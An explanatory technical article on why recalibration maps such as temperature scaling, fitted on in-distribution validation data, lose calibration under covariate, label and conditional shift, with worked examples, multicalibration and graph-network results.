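# Why recalibration fitted on in-distribution validation data breaks under dataset shift

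## Calibration, recalibration maps and dataset shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example labelling a chest X-ray "healthy" or "diseased". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output both an answer and a probability that it is right. People and other systems act on that probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. Both safeguards fail if the probabilities are wrong, even when most of the answers are right.

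Engineers usually correct such probabilities after training by fitting a small adjustment on held-out labelled data. The adjustment tends to work on new data of the same kind and to fail when the data change.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

For every input the network computes one real number per class. These raw scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

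pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. In symbols, with Ŷ for the answer, Y for the true label and P̂ for the confidence:

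P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The outer probability is taken over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a model can be calibrated on one distribution but not on another. The definition covers only the class the model predicts. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, distinguishes this from a stricter "full" calibration, which requires the predicted probabilities of all classes to match the observed frequencies.

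### Measuring calibration

The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Take 100 answers that fall into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
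|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09. The model is overconfident overall, with a mean confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.76. Suppose a second model has the same confidences but gets 50, 27 and 9 answers right in the three bins. Its accuracy is 0.86, so it is underconfident overall, but its ECE is also 0.09. The formula uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so the ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

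Dropping the absolute value restores the direction of the error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes this signed version, which is negative for overconfidence and positive for underconfidence. It is −0.05 for the first model and +0.05 for the second. Opposite errors cancel, which is why its magnitude is smaller than 0.09 here. According to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), an evaluation of Bayesian neural networks on shifted data, this rarely matters in practice because most models err in the same direction on nearly all their predictions. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cancellation by splitting the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which are 0.07 and 0.02 for the first model.

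The binned ECE is also positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance alone produces gaps between accuracy and confidence in a finite sample. Its size varies with the number and placement of the bins. The *V-ECE* experiments included two-class tasks built so that the true calibration error was known. Most of the estimators that fit their correction on the evaluation data, as binning does, overestimated it on 69 to 98% of the samples. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two reported ECEs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

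Two other measures need no bins. The log loss (also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) divides this distance by the number of classes, though not everyone does. In the example with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the log loss is 0.41 and the Brier score is 0.06 if the first class is the true one. If the second class is the true one, they rise to 1.41 and 0.34.

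Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. A classifier that gives every input the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, but useless. Proper scores penalise such a classifier, but they also mix calibration with the ability to separate the classes. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a model can have a lower Brier score than another despite being worse calibrated, if it discriminates much better. Studies of calibration therefore tend to report ECE alongside at least one proper score.

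### Fitting a recalibration map

A recalibration map is a function that turns a trained model's raw scores into corrected probabilities while the model itself stays as it is. It needs nothing from the model except the scores, so it works on a black box. The most popular map has a single parameter, the temperature T, which divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, T = 2 brings the confidence down from 0.67 to 0.51, and T = 0.5 lifts it to 0.87. The procedure, temperature scaling, has four steps:

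1. Set aside labelled validation data that played no part in training the network.
2. Run the finished network on these data once and store the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the validation labels.
4. Divide the logits of every future input by this T.

The separation in step 1 matters because a network does better on its training examples than on new ones. According to the scikit-learn guide, a map fitted on the training examples would leave the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than they should be.

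Step 3 is easy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the validation set. At that minimum, the log loss measured on the validation labels equals the log loss expected under the rescaled probabilities. Suppose a two-class network has a gap of 2.2 between its logits on every validation input. Its confidence is then 0.9, but it is right only 80% of the time. The log loss is lowest when the rescaled confidence is 0.8, which requires a logit gap of 1.39, so T is about 1.6.

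If the network makes no mistakes on the validation set, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted map gives every answer a confidence close to 1. This can easily happen by luck when the validation set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameter away from extreme values.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This never changes which logit is largest, so it affects only the model's confidence, not its answers or accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits with this property. They trace the idea to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a two-class forecaster's probabilities "vary too much" or not enough.

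Platt scaling (1999) is one of two older maps often discussed alongside temperature scaling. It is used for two-class problems and passes the raw score z through a logistic curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))), where a stretches the scores and b shifts them. Minimising the log loss on validation data gives a and b.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and fits the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error on the validation labels. It can undo any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits small samples, and the scikit-learn guide recommends it only above roughly 1,000 examples.

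Dozens of other recalibration maps now exist. *CalArena* compared them in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, and smooth maps generally did better than those that sort scores into bins.

### What one temperature achieved in 2017

Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling. They noticed that networks had become less calibrated as they became more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had a mean confidence close to its accuracy, while the 110-layer ResNet-110 had a mean confidence far above its own accuracy. They then tested six recalibration methods on 19 dataset-model pairs, covering images and text, and measured the ECE with 15 bins.

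| Dataset and model | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes), ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes), ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| 20 News (news articles), averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (news articles), averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 pairings. The exception was Reuters, where there was little miscalibration to correct. More flexible maps did no better overall. Matrix scaling replaces the single number with a full matrix and an offset, about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 validation images and raised the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%. When the researchers fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors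 were nearly equal. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is close to one-dimensional, so a single parameter is roughly enough to correct it.

These results rest on the paper's explicit assumption that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that for a long time most of the field tested new calibration methods only where the calibration and test sets came from the same distribution.

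### Kinds of shift

The source distribution p is the one used to fit the recalibration map, and the target distribution q is the one the map is applied to. Dataset shift means that p(x, y) and q(x, y) differ, where x is an input and y is its label. A joint distribution factors as either p(x)·p(y|x) or p(y)·p(x|y), so a natural way to classify shifts is by which factor changes. The everyday examples come from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

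Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from p(x) to q(x), but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be applied to cartoons of them, with the same definitions of cat and dog.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change from p(y) to q(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the label probabilities for a given input then usually change too. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough and 20% of people without it do. If flu prevalence rises from 10% to 30% and these rates stay the same, the probability that a coughing person has flu rises from 31% to 63%.

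Conditional shift, which the textbook calls concept shift, is any change in p(y|x). For example, the name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the right label for the same picture of a glass of cola depends on the region. Label shift usually changes p(y|x) too, so the categories overlap, and real cases often combine them. Four of the eight image tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied combined a change in class frequencies with another change, such as a new scanner or a new patient population.

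Image corruption is harder to classify. Researchers add blur, noise or compression artefacts to test images to imitate shift, and they commonly call the result covariate shift. Ovadia and colleagues use the term this way, as do *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023). The label is defensible as long as the corrupted images look like nothing in the source data, because then no pixel pattern occurs in both distributions with a different meaning in each.

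Stronger corruption can break the covariate-shift assumption that the probability of each label given the image stays fixed. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a handwritten 5 whose gaps fill with speckle until it looks like an 8, a 4 that closes up into a 9, and a dog that comes to look like the silhouette of a black cat as contrast drops. In the source data, a pattern that looks like an 8 is almost always an 8. Among corrupted images, the same pattern may well have started as a 5, and the benchmark still counts 5 as the correct label. The probability of each label given the pixels has therefore changed, which is conditional shift. These few illustrative images don't measure how often such changes occur, but they show that treating image corruption as covariate shift is an assumption. *Dive into Deep Learning*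 lists the gradual wear of traffic-camera lenses under concept shift.

### A fixed map and a changing relation

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues note in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* that existing methods fit the map on a validation set from the same distribution as the training data. In the two-class example above, the temperature of 1.6 reflects only that answers with a raw confidence of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on that distribution. If the target inputs produce the same logits but the network is right on only 65% of them, the map still returns 0.8. Ovadia and colleagues found this kind of failure on corrupted images, where the ECE after temperature scaling rose with the strength of the corruption. The map does not change after fitting, so it stays calibrated only when the relation between score and correctness that it encodes also holds for the target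 inputs.

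## What a map fitted on source data estimates

A recalibration map receives only a score. If a network gives two inputs the same score, the map must return the same corrected probability for both. The best it can do is return the average accuracy of all the inputs that share the score. Write r(x) for the probability that the network's answer to input x is right, S for the score, and p for the source distribution. The ideal map for the source is then

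rₚ(s) = Eₚ[r(X) | S = s]

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling both approximate this curve. Each point on it is an average over inputs that can be very different from each other. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a cancer classifier that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of patients of whom 60% have cancer. The classifier is calibrated, but the group could consist of some patients who all have cancer and others of whom only 20% do. They found that researchers often confuse a calibrated score with the true probability for the individual input.

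Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the expected squared error of a recalibrated score g(S) into three parts:

squared error = noise + grouping loss + E[(g(S) − rₚ(S))²]

The noise is the randomness that remains even when r(x) is known. The grouping loss is the variance of r(x) among inputs with the same score. A recalibration map can reduce only the remaining term, the calibration loss. In their example, a language model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 cuts the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16 and the ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, because the type of question determines whether the answer is right. On target data containing only those time questions, the recalibrated model would have a confidence of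 0.8 and an accuracy of zero.

### One score, two mixtures

The average also moves in less extreme cases. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.8 to inputs from two groups, and its answers to these inputs are right 95% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B.

| Distribution | Mix of A to B | Accuracy at score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 2:1 | (2 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.80 |
| Target | 1:2 | (0.95 + 2 × 0.50) / 3 = 0.65 |

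The score is perfectly calibrated on the source but 0.15 too high on the target. This is pure covariate shift, because each input gets the same score and has the same chance of a right answer as before, and only the mixture of inputs has changed. No function of the score alone fits both mixtures, because it has to return one number for 0.8. That number's errors on the two distributions add up to at least 0.15, so at least one of them is 0.075 or more.

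The same calculation works for any covariate shift. Let q be the target distribution and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) the density ratio, which is how much more common an input is on the target than on the source. Reweighting the source average by w gives

r_q(s) − rₚ(s) = Covₚ(w(X), r(X) | S = s) / Eₚ[w(X) | S = s]

In the example, w is 0.5 for group A and 2 for group B, the covariance is −0.15, and the denominator is 1. A covariate shift therefore breaks the map at a given score only if the inputs with that score differ in accuracy and the shift makes the more accurate or the less accurate ones relatively more common. If the shift makes all of them twice as common, the map remains correct at that score.

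A map fitted on source data can also be underconfident on the target. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, trained a small network on artificial two-class data and fitted an isotonic map on the source. For the target, they changed the spread of the inputs but kept the label probabilities for each input the same. Of the points with a recalibrated probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70 to 80% were positive in the source data, as they should be, but nearly 100% were positive in the target data.

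Real networks can give the same score to groups of inputs that differ in accuracy. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 504 networks trained on ImageNet. For each image, they measured the distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. They then compared accuracy between the fifth of images in the densest regions and the fifth in the sparsest, matched on confidence. The difference was statistically significant in over 80% of the networks, or 72% after a correction for the number of tests. Most networks were less accurate on the isolated images at the same confidence, and temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the difference. Even a small difference can be significant in samples this large, so these percentages show how common the problem is but not how severe. The results suggest that a shift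 towards unusual images will tend to lower accuracy at a fixed score.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the grouping loss of 15 pretrained vision networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and found that it was substantial for most of them. After isotonic recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or no grouping loss, which seems to conflict with the result of Xiong and colleagues. But their method gives only a lower bound, so a value near zero doesn't rule out differences between inputs. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, with no sign of it on familiar ones. Checking for grouping loss on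 source data alone may therefore miss the grouping loss that matters on the target.

### Other routes to the same error

Label shift changes the class frequencies at a given score even if the network was right about every source input. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) derives the new frequencies. Because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, one can multiply each class's source frequency at that score by the ratio of its new overall frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to sum to one.

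Suppose half the source patients have flu, and a model's answer "flu" with confidence 0.8 is right 80% of the time. On the target only 20% of patients have flu. The ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for flu and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for no flu, so the accuracy of that answer becomes

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6) = 0.50

At the same time, the accuracy of the answer "no flu" with confidence 0.8 rises from 80% to 94%. A single temperature changes both answers' confidences in the same way, so it cannot lower one and raise the other. If both answers were equally common at this confidence on the source, their combined accuracy would stay at exactly 0.80, and an ECE based on confidence alone would not change. This exact cancellation depends on the example's symmetry. Popordanoska and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest, and tested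 them on balanced data. Accuracy fell, and the calibration error, measured class by class, rose.

Conditional shift changes r(x) directly. If groups A and B keep their source mixture of 2:1, but accuracy in group A falls from 95% to 72.5% because the right labels for some inputs have changed, the average at score 0.8 is (2 × 0.725 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.65. This is the same average as after the change of mixture. Counting the unlabelled target inputs in each group would reveal the change of mixture, but not the drop in accuracy.

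### What survives covariate shift

If the score equalled r(x) at every input, all inputs with the same score would have the same accuracy. The covariance in the formula above would then be zero for any density ratio, so the model would stay calibrated under every covariate shift. Pampari and Ermon note that, in their artificial example, a network that had learned the true relationship between inputs and labels would have been calibrated on both source and target. Label shift and conditional shift would still make such a model miscalibrated, because they usually change r(x).

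Good calibration and accuracy don't establish that a model's score equals the true probability at each input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a two-class model that is perfectly calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, although its score differs from the true probability at every input. A recalibration map can't make the scores match the true probabilities, because it leaves the grouping loss in place.

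Multicalibration is a weaker requirement that someone can test on source data. It began as a fairness criterion, meant to stop a model from being systematically wrong about some part of the population, and it demands calibration within many overlapping subgroups at once. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let H be a chosen collection of functions of the input. The model is multicalibrated with respect to H if

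Eₚ[h(X) · (R − S) | S = s] = 0, for every score s and every h in H

If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this condition is ordinary calibration within the group. In the two-group example, the score 0.8 fails because it is 0.15 too low for A and 0.30 too high for B. A model that meets the condition gives 0.95 to A and 0.50 to B, so it is calibrated for every mixture of the two. A recalibration map cannot make this correction because it uses only the score, and the correction also depends on the input.

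The functions in H can also be weights instead of group memberships. As Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, summarise the known result, a multicalibrated model stays calibrated on the target if H contains the density ratio between target and source. The proof takes one line. Under covariate shift,

E_q[R − s | S = s] = Eₚ[w(X) · (R − s) | S = s] / Eₚ[w(X) | S = s]

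and the numerator is zero if w is in H. One model fitted on the source is thus protected against every target whose density ratio H contains, before anyone has seen data from those targets.

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) developed this connection for a related task, estimating the average outcome in a new population. The standard approach, propensity scoring, reweights the labelled source records to resemble the target and has to be repeated for each new target. Kim and colleagues instead train one multicalibrated model on the source and average its predictions over the unlabelled target records. They prove that the error of this method exceeds that of propensity scoring by at most the tolerance allowed in the multicalibration condition plus a term for how badly the chosen family of propensity scores fits the real shift.

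A test of the method used one US health survey (the source) to estimate 15-year mortality in another (the target). The mortality rate was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Method | Everyone | Age 18 to 24 | Age 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source average, uncorrected | 10.10 | 1.57 | 4.22 |
| Propensity scoring | 2.37 | 0.00 | 3.53 |
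| Random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) | 1.11 | 6.03 | 0.51 |
| The same forest, multicalibrated | 0.52 | 1.76 | 2.19 |

Multicalibration reduced the forest's error for the whole population and in 11 of the 12 demographic subgroups, all except people aged 75 and over. This is good evidence that the method works on a moderate shift between similar surveys, but not that it gives calibrated predictions at every score. The theorem uses a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy, under which the weighted errors average zero over all scores together. The theorem bounds only the error in the target mean, where errors at different scores can cancel.

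The protection also depends on choosing H well. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout under artificially strong shifts. A model multicalibrated with decision trees had small errors when a decision tree had generated the shift, but considerable errors when a logistic formula had. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) bounds the target error when H contains only an approximation of the density ratio, and the bound grows in proportion to the distance between the approximation and the true ratio. In Ye and Li's simulations, using more groups and finer score ranges slightly increased the prediction error, particularly when they split a limited sample into many small cells. Kim and colleagues note that multicalibration need not conflict with accuracy, since perfect predictions satisfy it.

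None of this covers conditional shift, because a function of the input alone cannot describe a change in the labels given the input. Wu and colleagues extend H to functions of both input and label. If H contains the joint density ratio of every possible target, then almost no further map of the score could improve the model on any of them. But a model that meets the extended condition may not exist. If H includes the label itself, for instance, the model would have to predict every label exactly, which is impossible when labels are noisy.

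### A lower bound from accuracy and mean confidence

Accuracy and mean confidence already reveal part of the damage. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade answers, derive a lower bound that holds for any recalibration map g and any distribution. Let π be the accuracy, μ the mean of the recalibrated score g(S), and CE the calibration error, which is the ECE without bins:

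CE = E| P(R = 1 | g(S)) − g(S) |

Averaged over all inputs, P(R = 1 | g(S)) is the accuracy π, and g(S) is μ. Without the absolute value, the gaps would therefore average π − μ. An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), so

CE ≥ |π − μ|

The same argument works for the binned ECE.

Suppose that accuracy and mean confidence after recalibration are both 0.80 on the source, and that accuracy falls to 0.65 on the target. If mean confidence stays at 0.80, the calibration error is at least 0.15, which is the exact error in the two-group example. If mean confidence falls to 0.72, the error is at least 0.07. The lower bound is zero only if mean confidence falls as much as accuracy does. Because the source-fitted map does not change, this happens only if the network's raw scores fall by the right amount on the target.

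Afrin and Shihab also express the bound through the drop in accuracy between source (s) and target (t):

CEₜ ≥ |πₜ − πₛ| − |μₜ − μₛ| − |πₛ − μₛ|

The last term is zero if the map's mean confidence on the source data equals its accuracy there. This version is looser because it subtracts the size of any change in mean confidence, whether confidence rises or falls. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 while mean confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the calibration error is at least 0.20, but this formula gives a lower bound of only 0.10.

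Afrin and Shihab show that a small gap proves nothing, using an example in which the score is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability and the map leaves it unchanged. The score is the probability that a given answer is right, so it can be below 0.5.

| Distribution | Accuracy at score 0.25 | Accuracy at score 0.75 | Overall accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
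| Unchanged target | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reversed target | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both targets have the same scores and overall accuracy as the source, so the accuracy gap is zero for both, and so is the lower bound. On the reversed target, the score is 0.50 too low for half the answers and 0.50 too high for the other half, so the errors cancel in the mean. Afrin and Shihab obtain the reversal by conditional shift, but a change of mixture could also produce it. If the inputs at each score consisted of some that the model always gets right and some that it always gets wrong, swapping their proportions would be enough.

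Temperature scaling could not correct the scores on the reversed target even if it were fitted on target labels. No temperature reverses the order of the two scores, so the log loss keeps falling as the temperature rises. In the limit, every answer gets a score of 0.5, which is calibrated but does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

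## Why the right temperature depends on the kind and severity of shift

The lower bound shows how large the calibration error must be, but it doesn't give the temperature that would remove it. That temperature follows from the log loss, which temperature scaling minimises.

### What fitting T balances

Write β for 1/T, zᵢₖ for the logit of class k on input i, and zᵢ* for the logit of the true class. The average log loss over n validation inputs is

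L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log Σₖ exp(β·zᵢₖ) − β·zᵢ* ]

and its derivative is

dL/dβ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₖ pᵢₖ·zᵢₖ − zᵢ* ]

where pᵢₖ is the softmax probability of class k at temperature T. The sum over k is the logit the true class would have on average if the model's own probabilities were correct. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

average logit of the true class = average logit expected under the softmax

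Guo and colleagues derive temperature scaling from this condition. They prove that temperature scaling has the highest entropy of all the ways to assign probabilities that satisfy the condition, meaning that it spreads the probabilities as evenly as the condition allows.

With two classes the condition becomes simpler. Let dᵢ be the gap between the two logits, cᵢ the confidence at temperature T, and Rᵢ 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

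Σᵢ dᵢ·Rᵢ = Σᵢ dᵢ·cᵢ

Fitting T therefore makes confidence match accuracy on average, weighting each answer by its logit gap. Right answers lower the fitted T, and wrong answers raise it.

In the earlier example, every logit gap was 2.2 and the network was right 80% of the time. The left side is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 per input, and T = 1.6 makes the right side 1.76 as well. On target data with the same logits but 65% accuracy, the left side falls to 1.43. The right side stays at 1.76 because it depends only on the logits and the fitted T. Making the two sides equal again would take a T of about 3.6.

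*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) tentatively argues that shifted data need a different map because they are usually more difficult, where difficulty is the share of inputs the model gets wrong. The balance above supports part of this explanation, but it also depends on the logits, which a shift can change too.

### A worked example with two classes

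Suppose two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common, and each input is a single number x. Within class +1, x has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Within class −1 the mean is −m and the variance is the same. The network's raw logit for +1 against −1 is 4x, so it answers +1 whenever x is positive. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of +1 are

log [ exp(−(x − m)²/2v) / exp(−(x + m)²/2v) ] = 2mx/v

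Dividing the raw logit by T gives exactly these log-odds if 4x/T = 2mx/v. The right temperature and the accuracy are therefore

T = 2v/m and accuracy = Φ(m/√v)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At this temperature the probability is correct for every x, not only on average. The last column of the table shows the mean confidence if one keeps the temperature of 2 fitted on the source.

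| Distribution | m | v | Right T | Accuracy | Mean confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 84% |
| Added noise | 1 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 88% |
| Weaker signal | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 69% | 80% |
| Lower contrast | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 84% | 74% |

Noise scatters the inputs further from zero, which makes the logits larger. Confidence therefore rises while accuracy falls, leaving the model overconfident by about 19 percentage points. With a weaker signal, the two classes move closer together and the logits shrink a little, so confidence falls along with accuracy and the calibration error is roughly half as large as under noise. Lower contrast halves every input x. The network makes the same mistakes as before, but its logits are half as large, so T = 2 is too strong a correction and leaves the model underconfident by about 10 points.

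Accuracy alone therefore does not determine T. Added noise and a weaker signal both lower accuracy to 69%, but the noise requires T = 8 and the weaker signal requires T = 4. Using T = 8 for the weaker signal would lower mean confidence to 61%, well below the accuracy.

Accuracy can also fall without changing the right temperature. Suppose the target contains only the source inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, where the classes are hardest to tell apart. Accuracy drops to 62%, but the log-odds at each x are still 2x, so T = 2 remains correct and mean confidence also drops to 62%. This covariate shift does not harm calibration, because inputs with the same score have the same accuracy. The three shifts in the table are conditional shifts, which change the probability of each label given x.

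The right temperature also depends on how severe the shift is. With m fixed at 1, it is 2v, so it grows in proportion to the noise variance.

| Noise variance v | Right T | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 4 | 76% |
| 4 | 8 | 69% |
| 9 | 18 | 63% |

So even a temperature fitted on noisy data is correct for only one strength of noise. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, saw the same problem on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 types of corruption, each at five severities. They treated each combination of type and severity as a separate domain and added the clean images as another, for a total of 76. With one temperature fitted on all the domains together, the model looked well calibrated on the pooled data but was much worse calibrated on individual domains, such as the one with the strongest Gaussian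 noise.

### The calibration slope in graph networks

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, does the same calculation for graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The strength of the resulting signal depends on homophily (h), the share of links that join two nodes of the same class.

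The model has two equally common classes whose features lie around +r and −r, with random noise on top. The network averages the features of a node's d neighbours and passes the result to a linear classifier that is calibrated on the source graph. A share h of the neighbours pull the average towards the correct class, and the rest pull it towards the wrong one. This leaves a signal of (2h − 1)·r. The variance of the average is

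(4h(1 − h)·r² + noise variance) / d

where the first term comes from the random mix of neighbours and the second from their features. With many neighbours the average is close to normally distributed, so the problem reduces to the two-class example above.

Let σ be the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and let t be the size of the source-calibrated logit. Bahi proves that

confidence = σ(t) and accuracy = σ(κt)

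with a single number κ, the calibration slope, for the whole target graph. The model is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. The optimal temperature, applied on top of the source correction, is 1/κ. In the table of four distributions, κ is 0.25 for added noise, 0.5 for the weaker signal and 2 for lower contrast.

With ρ for the ratio of r² to the noise variance, and hₛ and hₜ for homophily on the source and target graphs, the slope is

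κ = (2hₜ − 1)(1 + 4hₛ(1 − hₛ)ρ) / [(2hₛ − 1)(1 + 4hₜ(1 − hₜ)ρ)]

Suppose the source graph has a homophily of 0.8 and ρ = 1. If homophily rises to 0.9 on the target, κ is 1.61 and the right temperature is 0.62. If it falls to 0.7, the right temperature is 1.7, and at 0.6 it is 3.6. At 0.5 the neighbours carry no information about the class, so κ is zero and no finite temperature is high enough. Below 0.5 the network is wrong more often than right, which no temperature can correct.

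Bahi also covers extra noise in the features. If γ is the added noise variance divided by the original one, then

1/κ = 1 + γ / (1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ)

This is always above 1, so added noise can only make the model overconfident. This case is a conditional shift, like the added noise in the two-class example, although Bahi calls it covariate shift. Covariate shift in the strict sense can also cause underconfidence, as it did in Pampari and Ermon's artificial example.

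The slope also gives an upper bound on the calibration error. The logistic function never rises faster than 1/4 per unit, so

ECE ≤ ¼ · |κ − 1| · (average size of the logits)

The bound can be loose. For added noise in the two-class example it is 0.67, while the actual error is 0.19.

In simulations with a source homophily of 0.8, Bahi varied the target homophily from 0.55 to 0.9. The ECE grew from 0.004 at the source to as much as 0.25, and the optimal temperature brought it back to 0.02 or less. Over a wider grid of homophilies and noise levels, the predicted temperature correlated with the oracle temperature at r = 0.99, with a mean absolute error of 0.11. The simulated graphs came from the same model as the formula, so this close match mainly confirms that the approximation for large numbers of neighbours already works at around 20. The simulations provide little evidence about graphs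 that violate the model's assumptions.

Those assumptions are strong. The features are Gaussian, homophily is the same throughout the graph, and the classifier is linear and already points in the best direction. For deep nonlinear networks, Bahi expects the formulas to hold only qualitatively, and they are least informative when accuracy is near chance. For more than two classes, Bahi shows how homophily rescales the average signal but does not derive the exact slope. The number of neighbours, d, also cancels out of the formula only if it stays the same. Before it cancels, κ is proportional to d, so a node with twice as many neighbours should have half the temperature. The theory is therefore most useful for predicting the direction of the error and how it grows with severity. A single oracle temperature worked well on five real graphs, but finding it without labels was much harder.

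### When one temperature is enough

If κ is the same for every input, a temperature of 1/κ makes the model's probabilities equal to the true ones. Bahi shows that using a different temperature for a non-negligible share of the nodes raises the expected log loss. A separate temperature for each input can therefore help only if the shift affects inputs differently.

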